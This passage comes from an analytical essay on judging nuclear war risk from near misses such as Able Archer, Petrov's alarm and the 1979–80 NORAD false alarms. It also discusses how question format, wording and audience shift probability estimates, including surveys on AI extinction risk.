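The actions of the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, are better evidence. It held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was a member, said the exercise never came to its attention. Andropov was seriously ill and could have consulted advisers from his sickbed, but his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits. This evidence is not conclusive, because historians still have no general access to the KGB's archives.

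Both sides cite some of the same sources. In July 1981 Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". Miles quotes this to show that Andropov did not expect an attack. The National Security Archive includes his next words, "Maybe I am wrong", and concludes that he thought an attack was at least possible. Both sides also cite Viktor Yesin, a general in the Soviet missile forces, who said his forces went on combat alert during Able Archer but commanders knew NATO was only holding an exercise.

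Nate Jones, who worked at the National Security Archive, argued that Soviet leaders feared Able Archer might be a real attack. The Archive's best evidence is a statement by the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, just after the exercise that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for aggression. Ustinov said this in a newspaper while Moscow was campaigning against the new missiles, so it could have been propaganda. But the following February, a confidential Soviet military journal, which was not meant for foreign readers, made the same point.

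Gordon Barrass, a former British intelligence official, is harder to classify. Miles counts him among the sceptics because Barrass thinks Soviet observers knew they were watching an exercise and stayed calm. But a letter in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) praises his argument that Able Archer offers lessons for handling tense situations, while correcting some of his facts.

The evidence best supports a view close to that of Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in 1983. In a later statement quoted by the National Security Archive, he said the Soviets might not have believed an attack was imminent, but he did not think they were "crying wolf". Andropov and some of his colleagues seem to have long feared a surprise attack, but there is much less evidence that they expected one in November 1983.

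### Did forces move, and was war likely?

Nobody seriously disputes that some Soviet forces moved, but accounts differ on how unusual the movements were and what they meant. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV* describes an "unprecedented" Soviet effort from 1 November to collect signals from the Able Archer exercise. Miles sees the alerts as a normal response to a large series of NATO exercises. Officers at some missile bases were told that the risk of attack was higher because of the Soviet national holiday on 7 November, not because of Able Archer.

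Miles also points out that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the stage of nuclear use, when a real attack would have been easiest to hide. It would be odd for leaders who feared such an attack to end the alert then. But this argument depends on exact dates, and the dates differ between sources. According to the board's report, most flights were suspended until 10 November. Miles dates the exercise to 7–11 November, while Perroots recalled that it began on the 3rd.

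The two sides disagree less about the likelihood of war than their titles suggest. The National Security Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch, but argues that the confrontation increased the risk of war by miscalculation. Miles replies that a pre-emptive strike would have needed the Politburo's involvement, and that the Politburo did not even discuss the exercise. This makes a deliberate Soviet attack very unlikely. It is weaker evidence against the danger that worried Perroots, which was that American forces would raise their alert in response to the Soviet one and each side would then react to the other. The Americans did not raise their alert, so archival records cannot show how Moscow would have responded if they had.

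Sean Maloney, a Canadian military historian, thinks the events of November 1983 were possibly less dangerous than accidents involving Soviet nuclear forces over the next two years. He says nobody has studied those accidents as thoroughly as American ones.

Opened archives can make a past crisis look more dangerous, as the evidence of hidden warheads in Cuba did, but they can also make it look less dangerous. The American files released in 2015 and 2021 made the 1983 scare look more serious, while East European and Soviet records have mostly made an imminent war look less likely. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that Soviet leaders expected an attack. If the air alert was twice as likely when they expected one, learning of it raises that belief to 33%. If the Politburo's silence was three times as likely when they did not, learning of that as well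 lowers the belief to 14%. Someone who had read only the American files could therefore become more worried, while someone who had read both sets could end up less worried than at the start.

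## What near misses can and cannot show about the level of risk

A near miss is an event that moved towards catastrophe but stopped short. Investigators can measure the distance in metres between two aircraft that pass too close to each other, but there is no such measure of how close a false alarm came to nuclear war. Historians disagree about how far the two sides moved towards war in the 1983 scare, and there is similar disagreement about most other events called near misses.

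*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes a state as having, at any moment, some inclination to use nuclear weapons and a threshold that this inclination must reach before it uses them. War starts when the inclination reaches the threshold, and a near miss is a moment when it came close. In one account of the submarine B-59, the captain reached his own threshold but Arkhipov did not reach his. In other accounts, the captain never reached his threshold. Outsiders know neither the inclination nor the threshold, so they can only give a range for each and estimate the chance that the ranges overlap.

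An event is easier to judge when we know what stopped it and what else would have had to go wrong. If a routine check cancelled a false alarm, and several more checks stood between the alarm and a launch, the system had a margin of safety. If leaders could have ended a crisis whenever they chose, they controlled it, however frightening it was. Voorhees sees the Cuban missile crisis this way. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) explains that scholars treat nuclear crises as a group with a common logic but disagree about what that logic is. Those who believe that nuclear weapons discourage escalation at every level will find few near misses in any list of crises.

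### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979 a massive Soviet missile attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake, as newspapers did at the time. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

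Officers cancelled the alert because neither of the two systems they relied on showed an attack. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes these systems as satellites that could detect missile launches almost anywhere on Earth and radars that could detect the missiles approaching.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD's computers sent out routine messages that normally reported "000" missiles, and the fault changed some of the zeros to 2s, so that first 2 and then 200 missiles seemed to be coming from Soviet submarines. Bomber crews started their engines, and Minuteman missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. But different command centres saw different numbers at different times, and the satellites and radars showed no missiles. The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the computers to find it.

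Both American alarms were false alarms that the system caught, judging by what stopped them. One story makes them look closer to disaster. Robert Gates wrote in his memoirs that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and was a minute away from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to June 1980. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits 1979, but the figure of 2,200 looks more like the result of a chip that turned zeros into 2s, which would fit 1980. On either date, Carter would have had to order retaliation even though the radars and satellites showed no attack.

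Petrov's alarm is harder to classify. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of an early warning bunker south of Moscow when a satellite system reported five American missiles. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he had no hard evidence. According to *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013), Petrov later explained that the system had been working for only a few months, that an attack with five missiles made no sense, and that he had "a funny feeling" in his gut. Sunlight had triggered the satellite's sensors.

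This false alarm can more reasonably be called a near miss, because Soviet procedure called for one man to pass it on as real, and he stopped it on his own judgment. But if he had passed it on, his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and decide to fire before any missile landed. Nobody knows how likely they were to do either.

### More near misses, more danger?

People draw opposite conclusions from near misses. Chatham House, a British policy institute, sees a long list of them as a sign of danger. It concludes that the world has been lucky, because on several occasions individuals prevented disaster, often by disobeying instructions. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and finds that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were almost always careful. Tertrais takes the absence of a single disaster in such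 a long list as a sign that the safeguards are good.

The number of near misses can't settle how high the risk was, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there have been 20 near misses and no war, and that each near miss had the same, independent chance of becoming a war. Suppose also that you initially think this chance is equally likely to be 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

| Chance that a near miss becomes a war | Chance of 20 near misses without a war | Belief in this chance afterwards, starting from one third | Chance of a war in the next 20 near misses |
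|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 6% | 88% |
| 1% | 82% | 43% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 51% | 2% |

The absence of war is evidence against a 10% risk, but it does little to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Weighting each risk level by its updated probability gives a 14% chance of war in another period like this one.

Now suppose historians discover that there were 40 near misses in that time. If you were certain that each had a 1% chance of becoming a war, your estimate of the chance of war in a similar period would rise from 18% to 33%. But if you started out unsure, as in the table, the extra 20 peaceful endings would also make you think each near miss was less dangerous, and your estimate would rise only from 14% to 17%. More near misses do mean more chances for a war, as the pessimists say, but each peaceful ending is also evidence of good safeguards, as the optimists say, and in this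 example the two effects nearly cancel.

Even counting near misses requires judgment. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) recognises only a handful of crises since 1945 in which nuclear use was remotely plausible, while Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents.

### Hellman's case for 1% a year

Hellman looks beyond the count to how close each event came to nuclear war. He compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Sixty-six tails in a row don't reveal much about the chance of heads, but it matters whether the coin fell flat at once or teetered on its edge first.

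His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. A tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Concorde's tyres had already been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a tank. Engineers could have used fires on other aircraft to estimate how likely the last two steps were, and seen the danger before anyone died.

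Nuclear war has no equivalent of other aircraft to study. Hellman suggests using war games and failures of conventional deterrence to estimate the chance of the last steps to war, but his own figures show how thin the evidence is. He thinks around 25% is reasonable for the chance that B-59 would fire its torpedo, because one of the two officers wanted to. For the 1999 confrontation at Pristina airport in Kosovo, he starts from 50%, because an American general was willing to risk combat with Russian troops and a British general refused. Counting two officers this way gives 50% whether the reluctant one was wavering or would never have agreed.

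In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) estimates the overall risk more simply, by ruling out figures that are too high or too low. At 10% a year, the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war, so 10% is too high. At 0.1% a year, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely, which he finds too optimistic. That leaves 1% a year as the nearest power of ten.

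Hellman's case against a risk of 10% a year is sound, but his case against 0.1% rests on the Cuban missile crisis. He reasons that one such crisis in 66 years implies about 15 in 1,000 years, and that at least one of the 15 would probably end in nuclear war. Fifteen crises would produce one war on average if each carried a 6.7% risk, so he has to assume that a crisis like Cuba is at least about that dangerous. That is a judgment Bundy would have rejected. At his estimate of 1 in 100 per crisis, such crises would add only 0.015% a year to the risk of nuclear war.

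Even at a 10% risk per crisis, major crises would add just 0.15% a year. Most of Hellman's estimate of 1% a year must therefore come from smaller crises, accidents and false alarms, whose danger is even harder to judge. Hellman reports that he informally polled about 1,000 people and the vast majority found 10% too high and 0.1% too low. Their agreement shows that his argument is intuitive, but they had no more evidence than he did about the danger from these other sources.

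Hellman's earlier model, from 2008, covered only crises like the Cuban missile crisis and gave lower figures. According to Baum and colleagues, he assumed that events that could start such a crisis happen at a rate of 0.06 a year, and that a third of them grow into one. He put the chance that a crisis would lead to nuclear use at 10% to 50%, and used the same range for the chance that nuclear use would become a full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance of full-scale nuclear war each year. Baum and colleagues point out that the first two inputs look like historical data but rest on three events, and that with slightly different luck there could have been one or five. Hellman has since written that he once chose cautious figures to avoid seeming alarmist, but now aims for accuracy.

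### Lundgren's estimate of more than 50%

Lundgren gives a retrospective estimate of how likely nuclear war was. He considers three routes to war and puts the chance at 61% over the first 66 years of the nuclear age, with practically all of the risk coming before the Cold War ended in 1989.

For crises, Lundgren starts with estimates from people who were involved in the Cuban missile crisis. He averages the midpoint of Kennedy's range, 41.7%, with Bundy's 1% to get 21.3%, treating Kennedy's odds of war as odds of nuclear war. He then lowers this figure because Cuba ended without an invasion or a similar provocation, and lowers it again because the other Cold War crises, which he counts together as a second Cuba, also ended peacefully. The result is 7.5% for each, or 14.3% for the two combined.

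His second route is a mishap that someone mistakes for an attack. He gives each false missile warning a weight of 5, because leaders would have 15 minutes or less to decide. Any other mishap gets a weight of 1 during a crisis and 0.5 in calmer times. The weights add up to 100. He starts from a 10% chance that a mishap of weight 1 would fool someone, then cuts this to 1.4% because he finds only one real mistake in the period. He puts the chance that such a mistake would end in war at 76% for the 1979 alarm, 51% and 30% for the two in June 1980, and 30% for Petrov's. The result is a 34.9% chance of nuclear war by mishap during the Cold War.

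Together, these two routes give a probability of 44.3%. To get above 50%, Lundgren includes events that could have happened but did not. One is a large conventional war, which he thinks would have become nuclear 65% of the time. Another is a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis but after about 1976, when he assumes both sides were under pressure to launch as soon as they got a warning. He puts the risk of nuclear war in such a crisis at 36.9%, compared with 14.1% for the actual Cuban crisis.

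Lundgren counts only one mistake, Petrov's alarm, and it is the most influential observation in his model. Petrov correctly reported that the alarm was false, but Lundgren counts it as a mistake by the Soviet command because the command's equipment and procedures should have led him to report an attack. That classification is defensible, but more than half of the estimated risk from mishaps depends on it. Without the incident, that risk falls from 34.9% to 14.6%, and the two-route total falls from 44% to about 27%.

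Able Archer, by contrast, hardly affects the estimate, although Lundgren counts it as three separate false warnings and gives each a 76% chance of causing a war if Soviet leaders had believed it. Leaving it out lowers the estimated risk from mishaps only to 33.2%, because with fewer peaceful endings on the list, the estimated danger of each remaining mishap rises, as in the example of the 20 and 40 near misses.

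Lundgren also guessed at many of the mishaps he counted. He started from a list of 20 by Alan Phillips, a radiologist who campaigned against nuclear weapons, and assumed 80 ordinary mishaps in all, partly because the Soviet Union probably had about as many as the United States and kept them secret. When he halves or doubles all ten of his main assumptions to lower the risk, his estimate falls from 61% to 16%, and when he changes them all the other way, it rises to 95%. Lundgren is right that this range doesn't justify believing whatever one likes, but the historical record contains little that would refute a reader who thinks his assumptions are too pessimistic by a factor of two.

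### Sixty incidents and no probability

Baum and colleagues built the most complete model of the three and declined to put numbers in it. They divide nuclear war into two kinds. In one, a state that feels threatened deliberately strikes first. In the other, a state wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack and fires what it thinks is a reply. The yearly rate of nuclear war is then

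R = (T × a) + (F × b)

where T is the number of serious threats a year, a is the chance that a threat leads to a deliberate first strike, F is the number of false beliefs about an attack a year, and b is the chance that such a belief leads to a launch. The full model splits these into 14 scenarios, and the 60 incidents show which of them the world has already begun to enter.

The list helps with T and F, but a and b depend on how close each incident came to war. Baum and colleagues call this a matter of subtle historical interpretation on which experts disagree, and they think any figures would require considerable guesswork. They are right about the guesswork, since Hellman and Lundgren had to guess to get an answer.

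| Model | What comes from the record | What comes from judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | 66 years without nuclear use; one crisis on the scale of Cuba | How likely such a crisis, or a lesser event, is to end in nuclear war | About 1% a year |
| Lundgren | No nuclear war; the known alarms and crises | The weights, the number of hidden mishaps, and the chance that a mistake leads to war | 61% over 66 years |
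| Baum and colleagues | 60 incidents | How close each one came, which they leave open | None |

### Careful people or lucky ones

Arithmetic supports Tertrais's conclusion. If each of his 49 cases had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been 0.6%. So most of them can't have been very close, and anyone who says the world was on the brink dozens of times is almost certainly exaggerating. People also showed restraint in many of the cases. In the three false alarms, for example, they looked for confirmation or doubted what they saw, and nobody fired.

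The political scientist John Mueller has long argued that people exaggerate nuclear dangers of every kind. His book *Atomic Obsession* contends that leaders who remembered the Second World War did not want to fight another, with or without nuclear weapons. If he is right, a surprise attack was so unlikely that an officer who saw missiles on a screen had good reason to suspect a false alarm. Near misses would then be less dangerous than they look, which would also explain why so many occurred and none led to war.

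But the arithmetic that rules out a 10% chance of war per case does not rule out 1%. With a 1% chance in each of the 49 cases, the total chance of war would have been 39%. To show that the total risk was small, a sceptic would need evidence that the average risk per incident was much lower than 1%, and the absence of war is not enough to establish that. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, an essay critical of nuclear alarmism, accepts that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war.

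*The Limits of Safety*, a 1993 study of accidents in the American nuclear command by the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, gives the best reasons to doubt the safeguards. After the June 1980 false alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that there could be more, but assured him that the people who read the data would leave "no chance" of any irretrievable action. Sagan argued, in the National Security Archive's summary, that the alarms were symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system, and that officials failed to learn from them because they preferred to blame a cheap chip or the wrong tape. He also argued that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests, or if relations with Moscow had been tense enough to make officers jumpy.

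Sagan's second point does more damage to the sceptics' case. A safeguard that works in calm periods may not work in a crisis, when officers expect an attack and have less reason to doubt a warning. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 are therefore little evidence of how the system would have performed in a crisis. The system did survive false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis, some of them at NORAD, but there were far fewer of those.

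The evidence on whether the military learned from false alarms is mixed. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that Sagan wrote before many of the documents on 1980 were public. In one of them, Brown mentions an additional false alert on 28 May, which supports Sagan's view that such failures were common. But NORAD did not launch fighters in June 1980, as it had in November 1979, and a declassified briefing published by the National Security Archive lists further changes. After 6 June, Strategic Air Command was to raise its readiness only after NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors had confirmed it directly. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, wrote that warning systems kept failing after 1980 but no longer set off alerts.

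Sagan's study makes Brown's "no chance" untenable, but it doesn't show that the chance was large. Neither Sagan's cases nor Tertrais's include a number that shows whether an average near miss had a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a war.

### How people judge what almost happened

Anyone who judges these events already knows how they ended. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once you know it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people the same facts about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were also told an ending judged it more likely than those who were not. The same bias would make a nuclear crisis that ended peacefully look less dangerous than it did at the time. It may partly explain why Bundy's figure for Cuba, given decades later, was so much lower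 than Kennedy's.

Other habits have the opposite effect and make the danger look greater. Writers choose incidents because they are dramatic, and tell each one as a chain of things that nearly went wrong, usually without listing the remaining safeguards. A reader who hears about Savitsky's temper and Petrov's gut feeling, but not about the hundreds of uneventful shifts in other bunkers, will probably overestimate the danger. No one has found a way to measure either distortion for nuclear crises, so correcting for them takes yet more judgment.

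How people interpret near misses may also depend on what they already believe about deterrence. Among the forecasters that Tetlock and colleagues questioned, those who thought the superpowers had often come close to nuclear war tended strongly to think that deterrence was fragile. The correlation between seeing close calls and judging deterrence robust was −0.79, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation. This could be because forecasters lost faith in deterrence after studying the incidents, because they interpreted the incidents to fit a view of deterrence they already held, or both.

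An estimate built on near misses can count one belief twice. An expert who thinks deterrence is fragile may for that reason rate Petrov's alarm as very close to war, and then cite the alarm as evidence that deterrence is fragile. To avoid this, experts could rate each step of an incident separately, such as how likely Petrov's superiors were to believe him, before estimating the overall risk. Their ratings would still be guesses, but readers could see which ones they disagreed with.

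Near misses are better evidence about how a war might start than about how likely it was. In the opening chapter of the volume that contains Hellman's chapter, Scouras writes that the most likely routes to nuclear use in the Cold War turned out to be different from the large, deliberate attack that preoccupied leaders. Knowing how a disaster might start can help people prevent it, even if they can't estimate its probability. Concorde's operators could have strengthened its tyres and tanks without calculating the odds of a crash, and Strategic Air Command could change its rules after June 1980 without knowing how close the faulty chip had come to causing a war.

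## How the way a question is asked changes the probability given

Two experts who agree about how close a false alarm came to war can still give different probabilities, because their answers also depend on how they were asked. Elicitation conditions are the circumstances in which a researcher obtained an estimate. They include whether people answer in words or numbers, which answers the scale allows, how the question describes the event, what period it covers, and what people read or hear just before answering. They also include whom the researcher asks, who replies, and what the respondents stand to gain. The best evidence about these effects comes from researchers who questioned the same people, or random subsets of one group, in different ways.

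### Words instead of numbers

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report, David Gray, expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable and approved the invasion, which failed within days. A figure might not have changed his mind, but in 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on one.

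By 1961 Sherman Kent had known about this problem for ten years, since he asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates what they had meant by "a serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent writes that the confusion of outside readers perhaps shook him less than learning that Board members who had worked on the text together had misunderstood each other. Committee members can accept the same vague phrase even when they disagree about how large the risk is.

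Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that assigned numbers to five phrases. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, for example, and "probable" meant about 75%. The lowest phrase, "almost certainly not", meant 7%, give or take 5 points, and only impossibility ranked below it. The chart therefore had no phrase for a 1% risk, though several Cold War estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war were about that size. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was giving language a false precision, and he gave up trying to have the chart printed in every intelligence estimate.

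In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, the writers and readers of such phrases, to give a probability for 41 of them. He counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people answered within 10 percentage points of the most common answer. Only 16 phrases met this standard. Agreement on "probably" was high, with 90% of analysts answering close to 75%. "Serious possibility" did not meet the standard, because only about half of each group answered within 10 points of the group's most common answer, which was 60% for analysts and 70% for policy officers. Wark offered only multiples of ten as answers, so his survey could not show what people meant by phrases for very small risks.

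Numbers reduce this confusion. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) tested how closely readers' interpretations of probability phrases matched an official scheme that gives each phrase a numerical range. Readers who saw numbers, alone or next to the phrase, matched the scheme better than those who saw only the phrase. They were also less prone to the "fifty-fifty blip", the habit of answering 50% to mean "I have no idea". The same habit may explain some of the answers between 50% and 59% in Senator Lugar's survey on nuclear attacks.

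Numerical forecasts can contain real information that broader verbal categories lose, despite the usual objection that numbers look more precise than the judgment behind them. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts of world events that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. Rounding the forecasts to the categories that intelligence agencies use, such as seven bands from "remote" to "nearly certain", made them less accurate. But the questions were about elections, economic growth and the like, so the result doesn't show that anyone can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 100,000.

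### Scales with no room for small risks

A numerical scale can also be too coarse for small risks. Some forecasters whom Tetlock and colleagues questioned in 1988 and 1997 complained that, with steps of 0.1, they had to round such risks to 0 or 0.1.

Rounding distorts both how high a risk seems and how it seems to change over time. Suppose a forecaster in 1997 thought the chance of nuclear war was a steady 0.4% a year.

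| Period | Forecaster's belief | Nearest answer on the scale | Annual risk implied by the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 25 years | 9.5% | 10% | 0.42% |
| 50 years | 18.2% | 20% | 0.45% |
| 100 years | 33.0% | 30% | 0.36% |

This forecaster would seem to expect ten safe years followed by sudden danger. Averaging many forecasters' answers helps if some round up while others round down, but not if nearly everyone's belief is below 5%, because then nearly everyone rounds down to zero.

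### One in twenty or one in 15 million

The largest known effect of a change in format comes from a survey run alongside the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its organisers asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%, compared with 1% among the tournament's superforecasters and 6% among its experts. For extinction caused by AI, the graduates' median was 2%.

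In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten examples of events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after examples | How many times lower |
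|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The odds format and the examples were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the fall. People usually see percentages in weather and election forecasts, where 2% is about as low as the numbers go, but they see odds in lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might therefore write 2% in one format and 1 in a million in the other. The examples could have lowered the answers too, by showing how unlikely a rare event can be. The respondents were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken that as a hint that their first answers were wrong. Researchers could separate these causes by randomly assigning people to answer in percentages or odds, with or without the examples.

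In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, discusses this result. He says that his team repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, and that several people chose the lowest number left. They may have misjudged the odds, or they may only have meant that the risk was tiny. If they only meant that, their number depended on the researchers' list, and it is a mistake to treat it as a measured probability.

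An estimate of 1 in 15 million looks too low for extinction from any cause, so we can't conclude that the examples corrected an exaggerated fear. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would last more than a billion years on average, while a typical mammal species lasts about a million. Humans are more widespread and adaptable than most mammals, but they also have nuclear weapons and can engineer viruses. The same comparison cannot show that 5% is too high, because our species' long survival is weak evidence about dangers that it has only recently created.

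When Karger gave the interview, nobody had tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. It should sway them less than it swayed the public, since superforecasters practise with probabilities and many experts already had a figure in mind. But even if the format lowered the XPT AI experts' estimates by a factor only a thousandth as large as it did the public's, their median for extinction from AI would fall from 3% to about 1 in 20,000.

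Well-informed people can also have an unusual idea of what counts as a low probability. Karger recalled a journalist asking Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and gave about 15%.

### A narrower question with a higher answer

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, one random group of AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 10% in another group, which was asked for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI.

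The question about failure to control AI should not have received the higher probability, because every such catastrophe is also one that AI advances cause, and the broader question includes others as well, such as deliberate misuse. Each researcher saw only one wording, so none contradicted themselves. But random groups of this size should hold similar views, so many of the researchers would probably have given incoherent answers if they had been asked both questions separately.

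Rounding may account for part of the difference. People tend to choose round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, so the median moves in jumps, and a few people changing their answers can double it. For example, if the share of a group answering 5% or less falls from 51% to 49%, and the next common answer is 10%, the median rises from 5% to 10%.

The narrower wording also suggests how the catastrophe would happen, which can make it easier to imagine. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this effect with a Cold War example. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the event it judged is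 a special case of the first.

The mismatch shows that a gap between 5% and 10% is too small to prove that two groups of researchers disagree if they answered different questions. It doesn't show which wording gave the better answer. People who read the broad question may have forgotten about loss of control and answered too low, or people who read the narrow one may have found the scenario it described too persuasive and answered too high.

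### Dates, periods and earlier questions

Surveyors can name a year and ask for the probability that something will have happened by then, or name a probability and ask for the year. Someone with settled beliefs should give matching answers. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, using one form of the question for a random half of the sample and the other form for the rest. Researchers asked for a year put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for a probability put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

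The gap was even larger when they asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would surpass people at all tasks by 2047, but did not reach 50% for all occupations until 2116. Machines that could do every task better should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. But the two questions had different introductions. People who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made their dates later. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which could also have made their dates earlier.

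The choice of format can even affect whether opinion seems to have changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined date for machines that surpass people moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant. Among those who gave probabilities for fixed years, a shift as large as theirs would arise by chance only 3% of the time, compared with 86% among those who gave years for fixed probabilities. With so few people, the 3% result may be a fluke, but anyone who had used only one format would have reached a more confident conclusion.

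The length of the period also matters, because Tetlock and colleagues note that people often underestimate how quickly risk adds up. Someone who believes the risk is 1% a year, but averages the yearly risks instead of compounding them, will answer 1% for a century instead of 63%. A researcher who asks that person for the yearly risk and compounds it could therefore get a far higher figure than one who asks about the century directly.

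Karger described a project in which 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The organisers also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including AI causing the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The worried group put this at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics' two answers are consistent because the second question covered more outcomes and a much longer time. A reader who saw only the first pair of numbers would think the sceptics dismissed the danger, when many of them mainly expected it to come later.

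### An audience before and after a talk

People's answers can also change after they hear an argument. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, which argues that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after the event, which included a 13-minute talk, a longer discussion in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and questions from the audience.

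About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven bands for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the bands, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

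The effect depended on how much people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's mean rose by 12 points. Among those who had heard a great deal, the mean rose by only 3 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, though ten people are too few to show a pattern.

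The audience may have learned something from the talk, in which case higher estimates could be reasonable. Some may also have wanted to please the speaker, although they answered anonymously. The study, which the speaker helped to write, had no comparison group that heard a sceptical talk or none at all, and it does not show how long the change lasted. It is still good evidence that newcomers' estimates depend on when they are asked. Argument seems to matter less for people with firm views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds during the months of the XPT, despite monetary incentives.

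### Who comes and who replies

Before Soares spoke, his audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. His talk raised the audience's estimate by 6 points, much less than the difference between the two groups. Some of that difference came from the question. Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that companies would face little outside interference. They also counted every answer in their lowest band, "under 5%", as 2.5%, so someone who thought the risk was one in a million was counted at 25,000 times that figure.

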